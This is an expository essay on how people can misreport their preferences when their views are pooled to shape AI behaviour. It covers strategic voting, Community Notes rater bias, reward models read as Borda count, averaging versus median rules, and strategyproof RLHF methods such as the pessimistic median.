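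Many value surveys also use rules that few participants understand. To exploit group-informed consensus, for example, a person must know the formula and guess which opinion group the software will put them in. Most people won't try, but Dellis and Kröger's results suggest that some who do will submit false answers that don't help them. An obscure rule can therefore make the data less accurate without benefiting anyone. It also doesn't prevent someone from doing the calculation and telling others the answer, as the German press did in Dresden.

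Some participants may care little about the result and want only to be heard. A person who is angry at AI companies might vote "disagree" on every statement, including ones they accept. This does not meet the definition of a misreport, because the person is not trying to change the result, but it affects the count in the same way.

In Community Notes, a system in continual use on the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate each other's notes. A bridging algorithm publishes the notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (Allen, Martel and Rand, 2022) analysed data from the pilot version, then called Birdwatch. Users were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its author was on the other side politically, and the partisanship of the people involved predicted ratings far better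 than the content of the notes did. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites further reports of politically motivated down-rating, and evidence that a wish to correct ideological opponents motivates many contributors. Its simulations suggest that a small minority of dishonest raters could suppress accurate notes.

The evidence from Community Notes shows that political loyalty shapes ratings, but not how many raters misreport. A conservative who marks a liberal's note as unhelpful may sincerely think it is poor, or may be trying to bury a note they know to be sound, and the data would look the same either way. Telling the two apart would take something like Germany's two-vote system, where the same people have a reason to vote honestly with one vote and tactically with the other.

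### When people want the same thing

In the cases discussed so far, people misreport because they disagree about what the result should be. In the 1990s, the political scientists David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that people with identical goals can also have a reason to vote against their own information.

Han (2026), in *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting*, illustrates this with a vote on whether to adopt strict measures against a virus. Everyone wants strict measures if the virus is dangerous and not otherwise, but nobody knows whether it is. Each voter has a private clue, and 90% of clues suggest danger if the virus is dangerous, compared with 40% if it is mild.

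Suppose there are three voters, the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset, and the other two voters follow their clues. The third voter's clue suggests danger, and on its own it makes the probability of danger about 69%. But the third vote matters only if the other two split, with one seeing a sign of danger and the other not. Such a split has a probability of 18% if the virus is dangerous and 48% if it is mild, because reassuring clues are rare when there is real danger. Given both the split and the third voter's own clue, the probability of danger falls to about 46%. The third voter should therefore vote against strict measures, even though their own clue favours them. With eleven voters, an even split among the other ten would bring the probability of danger below 2%.

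The earlier point that majority voting between two options is strategyproof applies when people know which option they prefer. Here their preference depends on a fact they are unsure of, and other people's votes carry information about that fact.

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that a poorly informed person may do best to abstain even if voting costs nothing, because the vote would matter only when it might overrule people who know more. *Voting as communicating mandates* notes that this could explain why many people leave parts of their ballots blank. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that requiring unanimity makes strategic voting more harmful. If one objection is enough to block a proposal, an objection matters only when everyone else is in favour, and that apparent agreement can persuade a doubter to suppress a sound objection. In Han's summary, strategic voters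 keep a constant probability of making a mistake under unanimity, whereas other thresholds allow them to reach the right decision.

In a value survey, similar reasoning could affect questions that are partly factual, such as whether a medical answer is safe or whether a certain refusal protects anyone. A rater might defer to what others probably know, and a participant who skips a statement might have a view but doubt that it is well informed. Organisers who treat each response as independent evidence would then misread the results. It is unclear how many people reason like this, because it requires imagining a tie and working out what the tie would imply, and laboratory participants tend to abandon much simpler strategies.

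When people do reason this way, the result can be better than if they had voted naively. Han studies large groups whose members may have different leanings but would all respond to the facts in the same direction. If these voters are strategic, every stable pattern of voting leads, with near certainty, to the decision a majority would favour if everyone knew the facts. If they just follow their own clues, this outcome is guaranteed only under extra conditions. Han also proposes a non-binding poll before the vote. In one stable pattern, people report their clues truthfully in the poll and then vote based on everything it revealed. Language models acting as voters adopted this strategy without being told about it. But these results depend on shared aims. If participants want different things from the same facts, some will have a reason to lie in the poll as well.

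### Is manipulation objectionable?

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in *In Praise of Manipulation* (2008) that democrats should not worry about strategic voting. They addressed two objections to it, one about sincerity and one about transparency.

The first objection assumes that manipulators are insincere, but Dowding and van Hees reply that only some of them are. A person who abandons a hopeless favourite for a tolerable front-runner is sincere in one reasonable sense, because they vote for the option they are trying to elect. In that sense, a Social Democrat who votes for the Christian Democrats in order to cost them a seat is insincere. Some familiar rules, including plurality, never reward this insincere kind of manipulation. Under plurality, moving a vote from a losing favourite to another option cannot make any third option win. If insincerity is what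 makes manipulation wrong, then the kind that plurality rewards is not wrong.

The second objection is that manipulation makes collective decisions opaque. Dowding and van Hees answer that even insincere manipulation need not be secret; parties sometimes openly ask their supporters to lend votes to an ally. Dowding and van Hees also answer that a lack of transparency is not always bad; most democracies protect the secret ballot.

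Strategic voting can also help the majority, as the ninth person's false vote for B did. Van der Straeten and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which most voters were divided between two acceptable candidates, so a third whom only a minority wanted could win. When the majority could see from polls or past results which of the two to support, they could unite and defeat the third.

One reply is that manipulation favours people who are good at it. Dellis and Kröger cite evidence that some groups, such as the wealthy, are better at voting strategically. In their experiment, participants with stronger numerical skills did better under the Borda rule, and those with graduate degrees did better under instant runoff. Choosing a simpler rule might not close the gap, since instant runoff produced more equal earnings than Borda did. In a consultation about AI, the advantage would go to people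 who know how developers process the answers, who are unlikely to be representative of the public. Strategic voters also rely on forecasts, so anyone who convinces them that an option has no chance can make it lose.

The other reply is that manipulation corrupts the record of what people value, as the ninth person's vote did. That vote is sincere by Dowding and van Hees's standard, so their distinction does not answer this reply. A misleading record may be tolerable in an election, whose main purpose is to fill an office. It does more harm if a developer later consults the results to draft rules for cases the vote did not cover. The defence of manipulation is therefore strongest when people will use only the outcome.

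For the same reason, a false statement of a moral view is usually worse than a tactical vote. Someone who casts a plurality ballot is asking to be counted in favour of an option, and everyone understands that the choice may be tactical. Someone who answers "disagree" when asked whether an AI should be respectful is telling the organisers their opinion. If the answer is false, it is a lie, and the organisers are likely to believe it. A false statement in a person's own words can mislead more people, because other participants may read it, take it as a sign of what their fellow citizens believe, and adjust their own views.

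It is not always clear to respondents whether they are stating a belief or voting for a rule. Huang and colleagues told their participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot, so someone could reasonably have treated "agree" as a vote to include a statement rather than a statement of belief. Organisers could reduce this ambiguity by asking separately what people believe and which rules they want the AI to follow. A tactical answer to the second question would then be less likely to be mistaken for a moral conviction, but people who expected their answers to the first question to influence the rules would still have a reason to distort them.

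## Exaggeration in reward learning and in averaging

Fitting a reward model to many people's answers amounts to holding a vote under a rule that can let people gain by lying. People can also gain by exaggerating when a developer averages their answers.

### How a reward model counts votes

For each prompt, labelers typically see two responses at a time and say which is better. The reward model has to give each response a score, *r*, that predicts these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The standard way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a labeler prefers response *y* to response *z* as

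exp(*r*(*y*)) / (exp(*r*(*y*)) + exp(*r*(*z*))).

The model predicts labelers' choices using only the gap between the two responses' scores. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, 73% of choices going to the higher-scoring response when the gap is 1, and 88% when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula treats disagreement as random error around one set of scores that everyone shares. If labelers disagree because their values differ, the fit still produces a single score for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the number of comparisons a response would win if everyone judged every pair.

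*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting model ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. If a response's score is too low, the model predicts fewer wins than the response actually gets, so raising the score improves the fit. Lowering a score that is too high also improves it. At the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate against the full set of responses therefore matches its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against that same set, so the response that wins more comparisons must have the higher score.

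The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. Real reward models are trained on a few comparisons per prompt and have to generalise from them, so they only approximate the Borda ranking. Some developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to both rules once ties are broken.

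Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money. Low-income students can't express how much is at stake by answering honestly, so they have a motive to misreport their preferences.

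### One false comparison

Suppose five people compare three responses. Three rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If everyone is honest, B wins with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. Now suppose one of A's three supporters reports A, C, B instead. B loses a point and C gains one, so A and B tie at 6, and A wins if the tie-break favours it. If a second supporter did the same, A would win outright by 6 to 5.

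The liar said nothing false about A. If the five people judge each pair separately, the liar's claim that C is better than B is the only false one among their fifteen answers. The lie is hard to detect because a reasonable person might believe it. The same indirect method works on public leaderboards. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from a site where people compare AI models in pairs, and found that a few hundred false votes could raise a model's rank. Spreading those votes across many pairs was far more efficient than voting only when the target model appeared.

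As with the ninth person's vote for B in the first example, the majority likes the result of this lie. Three of the five people prefer A to both B and C. Yet the model fitted to honest answers scores B above A and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B leads because everyone prefers it to C, so a false answer about B and C is enough to remove its lead.

### Why training harder makes the lie pay

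In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that training on pooled comparisons can be strategyproof, which seems to contradict the findings above. In their model, the finished AI faces the same kinds of two-way choices that the labelers judged and picks each option with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. People's preferences are weighted sums of known features, and labelers make no random errors. Under these conditions, the AI has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a labeler at random for each choice and following that person's view. This is a form of issue-by-issue voting in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

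In the five-person example, such an AI would choose A in 40% of cases whether or not the supporter lied. The lie would only move some of its choices from B to C, which the supporter likes less than B. The lie helps the supporter only if the highest-scoring response gets more than its proportional share.

Developers normally train a chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(*βr*). With a larger *β*, training favours high scores more strongly. The table applies this formula to the five-person example, assuming the model starts equally likely to give any of the three responses.

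| How the AI chooses | A, before and after the lie | B, before and after | C, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to comparisons won | 40%, 40% | 47%, 40% | 13%, 20% |
| After mild training (*β* = 1) | 38%, 41% | 51%, 41% | 11%, 18% |
| After strong training (*β* = 5) | 18%, 50% | 82%, 50% | under 0.1%, 0.7% |

With mild training, lying benefits a labeler only if they consider B much closer in value to C than to A. With strong training, it benefits them unless they like B almost as much as A. The incentive to lie therefore depends partly on the strength of training, which developers choose for other reasons and labelers never see.

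### Averaging people's answers

Developers could also ask people for numbers and use the mean. Suppose five people say how strictly an AI should filter medical questions, from 0 to 10. Their ideal levels are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so honest answers give a mean of 5.4. The person at 6 can report 9 instead, which raises the total from 27 to 30 and the mean to 6. Anyone who knows the other answers can make the mean equal their ideal level by reporting that level times the number of people, minus the sum of the other answers, if the result fits on the scale.

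The others can do this too. If everyone keeps adjusting until nobody can gain by changing their answer, the people at 2 and 4 report 0, and the person at 6 reports 10. Only the people at 5 and 10 give their real views. The mean is now 5, so the exaggerations have largely cancelled out, but a developer who looked at the answers would see a deeply divided group. Recruiting more people would not help, because each person would have less effect on the mean and so could report 0 or 10 with less risk of overshooting the result they want.

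Exaggerations don't always cancel out so well. In the Moral Machine, an online study, millions of people judged what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident, such as whether to sacrifice its passengers or pedestrians. A team that included some of the same researchers later proposed summarising each person's answers as a list of weights on features of the outcomes, and averaging the lists to guide the car. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how this averaging would affect a minority.

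In the model, everyone in the majority shares one list of weights, and everyone in the minority shares another. Each list is an arrow of fixed length, so people can misstate what they care about but not how much they care overall. The wider the angle between the two groups' arrows, the more dilemmas the groups disagree on. The average arrow lies between the two, and the closer it is to the minority's arrow, the more of the disputed dilemmas the minority wins.

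Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of disputed cases. By the paper's formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of them if the two groups' arrows are at right angles, and only about 13% if the arrows are 150 degrees apart. Opposing arrows largely cancel out, and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction.

If both groups are strategic, the minority does even worse. It can pull the average furthest by pointing its arrow at right angles to the majority's real one. But the majority can turn its own arrow the other way by just enough to cancel the pull, about 25 degrees against a minority of 30%. The average then matches the majority's real preferences, and the minority loses every disputed case. Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens whenever there is a stable outcome, in which each group's report is its best reply to the other's. If the groups are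 close in size and nearly opposed in their views, there is no stable outcome, and at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate, because each would independently want to pull the average in the same direction. Members would still need to know the size of each group and where the average would end up. The model is also much simpler than any real population, and it lets people report their weights directly instead of through comparisons. It shows that a majority can gain much more from strategic reporting than a minority can, even though the rule treats everyone alike. Random dictatorship would, on average, give the minority a share of disputed cases equal to its share of the population.

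### When exaggeration has a cost

People may dislike lying or risk their reputations by taking extreme positions in public. The examples so far leave out such deterrents, but Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, include them in a model of a platform that merges opinions from several channels. One of their examples is a city council that collects comments on a planning proposal through a website, a public meeting and a mailing list.

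Each person has a real opinion, expressed as a number, and may report a different number on each channel. The platform combines all the reports into a weighted average, called the consensus. People want the consensus to be close to their own opinion, but misreporting has a cost that grows with the square of the lie. Let *w* be a person's influence on the consensus through a given channel and *c* their cost of lying there. Their best report is

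opinion + (*w*/*c*) × (opinion − consensus).

People therefore report opinions further from the consensus than their real ones, but on the same side of it. This makes measured polarization exceed real polarization, because the gap between the most extreme reports is wider than the gap between the most extreme opinions, provided the people who hold those opinions have some influence. In a numerical example with six people and two channels, real opinions span a range of 2.5, but reports span 3.63 on one channel and 3.83 on the other. The person with the most extreme opinion, 1.5, loses little by lying, and reports 2.49 on the first channel and 2.77 on the second. The difference between one person's reports on the two channels is larger for people far from the consensus, so it could help a platform spot manipulation.

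The consensus is less vulnerable to exaggeration than the individual reports are. It shifts only if the people who can most easily influence it also tend to lean the same way. If people's ability to influence it is unrelated to their opinions, their exaggerations cancel out and the consensus is the same as if everyone had been honest. In the six-person example, the consensus moves from 0.083 to 0.231, mostly because of the one extreme person.

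Adding a channel can reduce manipulation, even if lying is easier there. A person's power to distort the result depends on the square of their influence on each channel, so spreading the same influence over more channels reduces that power. In the example, giving the second channel 22% of the weight reduces the distortion from 0.174 to 0.143. Once that channel has more than about 44% of the weight, the distortion is greater than with the first channel alone, and it reaches 0.441 if the platform relies entirely on the second channel. Even a small weight on the new channel can increase the distortion if people with extreme opinions are especially influential there.

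The effect of this exaggeration on a public consultation depends on how many people take part. If 1,000 people have equal influence on a single channel and *c* is 1, each person exaggerates their distance from the consensus by only 0.1%. Distortions would be large only if some people had much more influence than others or saw almost no downside to lying. Anonymous surveys may well come close to the second condition.

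### The price of a strategyproof method

Some proposed training methods keep each labeler's data separate, estimate what each person values, and then look for the policy that is best for the group. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two such methods are not strategyproof.

The first method maximises the labelers' total welfare. Suppose one labeler cares only about brevity and the other only about caution. Response *a* has 0.5 units of each quality, and response *b* has 0.75 units of brevity and no caution. If both labelers are honest, *a* wins with a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first labeler benefits by 0.5. If the first labeler instead answers as though they disliked caution as much as they like brevity, they appear to get nothing from *a*. Its total falls to 0.5, so *b* wins, and the first labeler's real benefit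 rises to 0.75.

The second method maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. The same lie works here if the second labeler cares equally about both qualities. Both labelers get 0.5 from *a*, and the second gets only 0.375 from *b*, so honest answers lead to *a*. But if the first labeler pretends to get nothing from *a*, the worst-off labeler appears to do better under *b*, so the method chooses *b*.

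A single liar can also eliminate almost all of the total welfare. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example with eleven labelers, ten value one quality with a strength of 1. The eleventh values a second quality just as strongly, and nobody values a third. Response *a* consists almost entirely of the first quality, and response *b* almost entirely of the third, with a trace (0.01) of the second. Honest answers lead to *a*, for a total welfare of about 10. But if the method accepts strengths of up to 10, the eleventh labeler can pretend to care only about the third quality, with a strength of 10. This is just enough for *b* to win, and total welfare drops to 0.01, all of which goes to the liar.

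Labelers can exaggerate in this way even though each comparison is a simple choice between two responses, because consistent choices imply strong preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The example relies on the liar claiming to care ten times as much as anyone else. Putting every labeler on the same scale would block this particular lie, but the brevity example shows that people can also gain by misstating what they care about. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) similarly concludes that when training combines several groups' preferences to maximise their total welfare and no money changes hands, groups can gain by misreporting under most circumstances.

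Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. With 1,000 labelers, that would be 0.1%.

The proof turns elections into training problems. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes a possible response. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1, and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. If the method doesn't use chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities:

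- One labeler is a dictator. Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last. The method picks the dictator's favourite, for a total welfare of 1, when the other response would have given almost *k*.
- Only two responses can ever win. If everyone's first and second choices are outside that pair, total welfare is close to 0.

For methods that use chance, the restriction to dictators or fixed pairs comes from Gibbard's later work on lotteries, which the appendix cites, and not from Gibbard and Satterthwaite, as the main text of the paper says. The appendix describes a problem in which every labeler has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A lottery among dictators always picks somebody's favourite, for a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost *k*. Rules limited to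 a fixed pair don't help, because there are so many possible compromises that at least one will hardly ever be chosen.

This part of the proof has a gap. Gibbard's theorem allows any rule that responds to only one person, even if it doesn't always pick that person's favourite. Such a rule could toss a coin between the person's top two choices. In the appendix's example, it would pick the shared second choice half the time and achieve about half the best possible welfare. This rule would also fail in an example where the shared compromise comes third and everyone values their top three choices almost equally. The gap doesn't affect the argument for methods that don't use chance.

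The bound also describes an unusual case, in which people's favourites are almost worthless to everyone else but there is a compromise that nearly everyone would love. Real disagreements may be milder. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a strategyproof rule on four sets of real preferences, including one about chatbot responses, and found that it lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by restricting the kinds of problem they handle and accepting a small incentive to lie, which lets them use a method based on medians.

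## Medians and issue-by-issue votes

People can gain by exaggerating when reports are averaged, because every change in a report moves the average. The median, which is the middle report once all of them are in order, moves only if a report crosses it. In the averaging example, five people's ideal levels for filtering medical questions were 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10, so the median is 5. The person at 6 could raise the mean to 6 by reporting 9, but they cannot raise the median. If they report 5 or more, it stays at 5, and if they report less, it falls, to 4 at the lowest. The person at 10 cannot raise it either. The people at 2 and 4 can only raise it, which moves it further from their ideal levels.

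This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that a person prefers the closer of any two levels on the same side of their ideal. Preferences between levels on opposite sides can go either way, so someone whose ideal is 6 may like 9 better than 5 or the reverse. Weymark (2011) recounts in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that Duncan Black argued in 1948 that preferences are single-peaked in many real decisions. Black showed that with an odd number of people, the median is strategyproof and also wins under pairwise majority rule. With an even number, there can be two middle reports, in which case the organisers need a tie-break.

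### Phantom voters

The ordinary median is one of a family. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules in which people with single-peaked preferences report only their ideal points. He identified every such rule that is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and is efficient, meaning that it never picks an option when everyone would prefer another. With *n* people, each of these rules takes the median of their *n* reports and *n* − 1 fixed numbers. Economists call the fixed numbers phantom voters. Five people need four phantoms, and the designer's choice of where to put them changes the result:

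| Positions of the four phantoms | Result for 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 5 | Takes the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 4 | Takes the second-lowest report |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | Takes the lowest report |
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | Stays at 7 unless all five want to move the same way |

The last row would suit a developer who wants to keep an existing setting unless everyone agrees it is too high or everyone agrees it is too low. All four rules are strategyproof as long as the designer fixes the phantoms before seeing any reports.

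If efficiency doesn't matter, the designer can use *n* + 1 phantoms. With five people, six phantoms at 7 would outvote them and always make the result 7. If people may have unequal power, even more rules are possible, and the designer has to choose a separate number for every possible subset of participants.

Weymark also shows that a rule for single-peaked preferences cannot be both strategyproof and efficient if it uses anything beyond people's ideal points. A designer who wants both properties must therefore ignore any second choices people report.

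People seem to vote differently under mean and median rules. *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment by Clemens Puppe and Jana Rollmann in which groups divided a budget. Participants voted sincerely much more often under median rules than under mean-based rules, which pushed their votes towards the extremes.

### When values lie on a line

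*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) contrasts two kinds of public building. People plausibly have single-peaked preferences over where to put a school or hospital, since they want it near them. Their preferences over where to put a prison are single-dipped, because the worst site is next door and sites get better with distance in either direction.

Some views about AI have a dip too. Suppose the person at 2 is replaced by someone who thinks half-filtered medical answers are the most misleading kind. Their least favourite level is 4, they like levels more as they move away from 4 in either direction, and their favourite is 0. If they report 0, the median of 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10 is 5. If they report 10 instead, the median is 6, which they prefer to 5.

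The requirement can be somewhat weaker than full single-peakedness. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) shows how far designers can relax it, which depends on how the rule distributes power. A dictatorship is the extreme case, because it stays strategyproof whatever preferences people hold.

Discussion may also bring people's rankings closer to fitting a shared line. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens gives its views on an issue before and after studying and discussing it. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings would all fit one line. That share tended to rise after discussion, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated well. Participants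 came closer to agreeing on what the choice was about, though they did not generally come to agree on the answer.

Even a partial shift of this kind helps a median rule. A person whose preferences are single-peaked along the ballot's line has no reason to lie, regardless of the other participants' preferences, so each additional person who fits that line is one fewer with a motive to misreport. But the group gains nothing if it settles on a different line. Discussion also lets participants learn what the others think, which makes it easier for those who still don't fit to plan a false report.

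### One issue at a time

An AI constitution deals with many questions that don't all lie on one line, so a designer can instead hold a separate vote on each. On a yes-or-no question, the phantom voters set the number of real votes a principle needs to pass. If five people vote alongside two phantoms at "yes" and two at "no", a principle needs three real votes. With one phantom at "yes" and three at "no", it needs four. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) sets out this connection between phantoms and winning coalitions in general, and extends it to decisions with several dimensions.

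Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou studied the yes-or-no case in 1991, using the example of a club whose members decide which candidates to admit. If each member's opinion of one candidate does not depend on who else gets in, a separate vote on each candidate is strategyproof. Each vote affects only one candidate, so a member cannot gain by voting against their real opinion. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou also proved that, conversely, any strategyproof rule that could admit every possible set of candidates must decide on each one separately. The guarantee covers only individuals acting alone, so members who trade votes across candidates may still gain.

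Economists call preferences separable when a person's view on one principle does not depend on which others are adopted. When principles interact, preferences are not separable, and a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose three people vote by majority on whether an AI should give detailed medical answers and whether it should always cite its sources. The first person wants both, but would rather have neither than detailed answers without sources, which is the outcome they like least. The other two oppose the citation rule and disagree about detailed answers. If the first person votes "yes" on both, detailed answers pass and citations fail. If they falsely vote "no" on detailed answers, neither principle passes, which they prefer.

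Logical links between principles can also make the results of majority votes inconsistent. If two principles contradict each other and nobody accepts both, majority votes cannot accept both either, because any two majorities share at least one member. This argument does not extend to three statements. In the tenure example, any two of the three majorities shared a member, but nobody belonged to all three.

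The median itself can be found through a series of linked yes-or-no votes. When the original five people vote on whether the filter should be at level 5 or above, three say yes. When they vote on 6 or above, two do. Everyone who says yes to the higher level also says yes to the lower one, so the majorities can't contradict each other. The median is the highest level at which a majority says yes.

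### The threshold in Collective Constitutional AI

Collective Constitutional AI set its cut-off of 0.723 according to the length of the list, so statements competed for places. If Huang and colleagues had announced that cut-off before the vote and accepted every statement that reached it, the statements would not have competed.

The rule would still not have been issue-by-issue voting, because the software sorted people into opinion groups using their votes on all the statements. Suppose nine of the ten people in one group approve of a statement, and four of the five in the other group do. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and narrowly fails. Now one of the nine changes their votes on other statements, and the software moves them to the smaller group. The approval rates become eight out of nine and five out of six, so the score rises to 0.74 and the statement passes, even though nobody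 has changed their vote on it.

If the groups were also fixed in advance, each statement's verdict would depend only on votes about that statement, and an extra "agree" could never hurt it. The rule would then meet the formal conditions. People's preferences would still have to meet their own condition, and it is doubtful that they do here, for two reasons.

The first is that principles share the training process. Constitutional AI applies only some of the principles at a time, so every addition to the list reduces how often the others come up. Someone who cares intensely about one principle then has a reason to vote against harmless ones. Huang and colleagues mention an alternative design that would keep every statement and use the popular ones more often in training. Voters would then compete over how often each statement is used instead of which statements are included.

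The second is that principles affect one another's meaning. The public constitution has one principle favoring the response least likely to harm anyone, and another favoring the response most willing to go along with the user's questions "without filter". A participant might support the second only if the first was sure to be included. Huang and colleagues included principles independently and left the trade-offs to the model, so voters could not know what a combination of principles would mean in practice. The opening ballot had two directly opposed statements, one placing the common good above individual rights and one placing individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither is among the final 75 principles, so the public constitution gives little guidance on this trade-off, even though people's other answers might have depended on it.

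### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the median to training on comparisons. They assume that each labeler values a response as a weighted sum of *d* known features, such as brevity and caution, and that the labeler's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that training can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range, regardless of the levels of the others. Their method, the pessimistic median, then works as follows:

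1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's *n* comparisons.
2. Around each fit, mark out the region of weights that the data cannot rule out. More comparisons make this region smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each labeler's region and take the median weight for every feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives a collection of medians.
4. Score each policy by the lowest value that any of these medians gives it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

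With unlimited data the regions shrink to points, and the method in effect becomes a separate majority vote on the direction of each feature. The best policy is as cautious as possible if the median weight on caution is positive and as incautious as possible if it is negative, so only the median's sign matters. If three labelers give caution weights of −1, 2 and 3, the first can claim −100 instead and the median is still 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, honesty is every labeler's best strategy, whatever the others report.

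The assumption that features move independently is essential. Recall the two responses from the earlier example: *a* has 0.5 units each of brevity and caution, while *b* has 0.75 units of brevity and no caution. If these are the only options, the policy cannot adjust caution without also changing brevity. Take three labelers:

| | Weight on brevity | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
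| Labeler 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Under the median weights, *a* scores 0.55 and *b* scores 0.525, so *a* wins. Labeler 1 prefers *b*, valuing it at 0.75 and *a* at 0.7. If they claim not to care about caution, its median weight drops to 0 and *b* wins. Real responses involve many such trade-offs, so the assumption is demanding for language models. For example, an answer can hardly be both very short and very thorough.

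With limited data the method is only approximately strategyproof, meaning that a misreport can gain at most a small stated amount. The reason is that noise in a labeler's own answers can flip the sign of a median, and a labeler who answers as though they felt more strongly than they do may prevent that. If the method could read a labeler's weights directly, honesty would again be that person's best strategy, even with noisy data from everyone else. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the gain from lying is no more than

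constant × *κ* × √((*d* + log(*k*/*δ*)) / *n*),

where *k* is the number of labelers. The factor *κ* is large if the comparisons a labeler judged reveal little about some of the policies the AI might adopt. Labelers can't influence it, because the developer picks the comparisons. Apart from that, four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The constant hides a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows. When people have very strong preferences, nearly all their choices go the same way and say little about the exact weights.

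If labelers are honest, the average welfare they lose relative to the best policy is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to √(*d*/*k*) and the other to *k*√(*d*/*n*), leaving out logarithms and coverage. The first term shrinks as labelers join, but the second grows unless each labeler also judges many more pairs. With 1,000 labelers, *k*√(*d*/*n*) is above 1 until each has judged more than a million pairs. In OpenAI's exercise, each participant's rankings amounted to between 30 and 120 pairs. This is only an upper limit, and the method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is weak for panels of that kind.

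The first term relies on a lemma that the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of labelers grows. This is true when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 40% give it −2, the median is 1 but the mean is −0.2. The method would then maximise a feature that reduces total welfare, however many people took part. Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that the method converges on the best policy therefore holds only when the spread of opinions is roughly symmetrical.

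### Menus and votes on deployment queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside how to estimate what people want and ask which rules are strategyproof once preferences have been recorded. They build on a general test from earlier work by Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. A rule is strategyproof exactly when, for each participant, other people's reports alone determine the set of possible results, and the rule always picks that participant's favourite from the set.

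In the filtering example, one person's ideal level is 6 and the others report 2, 4, 5 and 10. Under the median, this person can bring about only levels from 4 to 5. They like 5 best of these, and they get it by reporting honestly. Under the mean, they can bring about any level from 4.2 to 6.2, including their ideal of 6. But they get 5.4 if they report honestly, so the mean fails the test.

For an AI, the items on the menu are ways the finished model could behave. The test is exact but doesn't provide a way to construct a rule that passes it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that fully describing the strategyproof rules is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options. They instead study narrower families of rules. One is a form of issue-by-issue voting where the issues are deployment queries, the two-way choices the AI will face in use.

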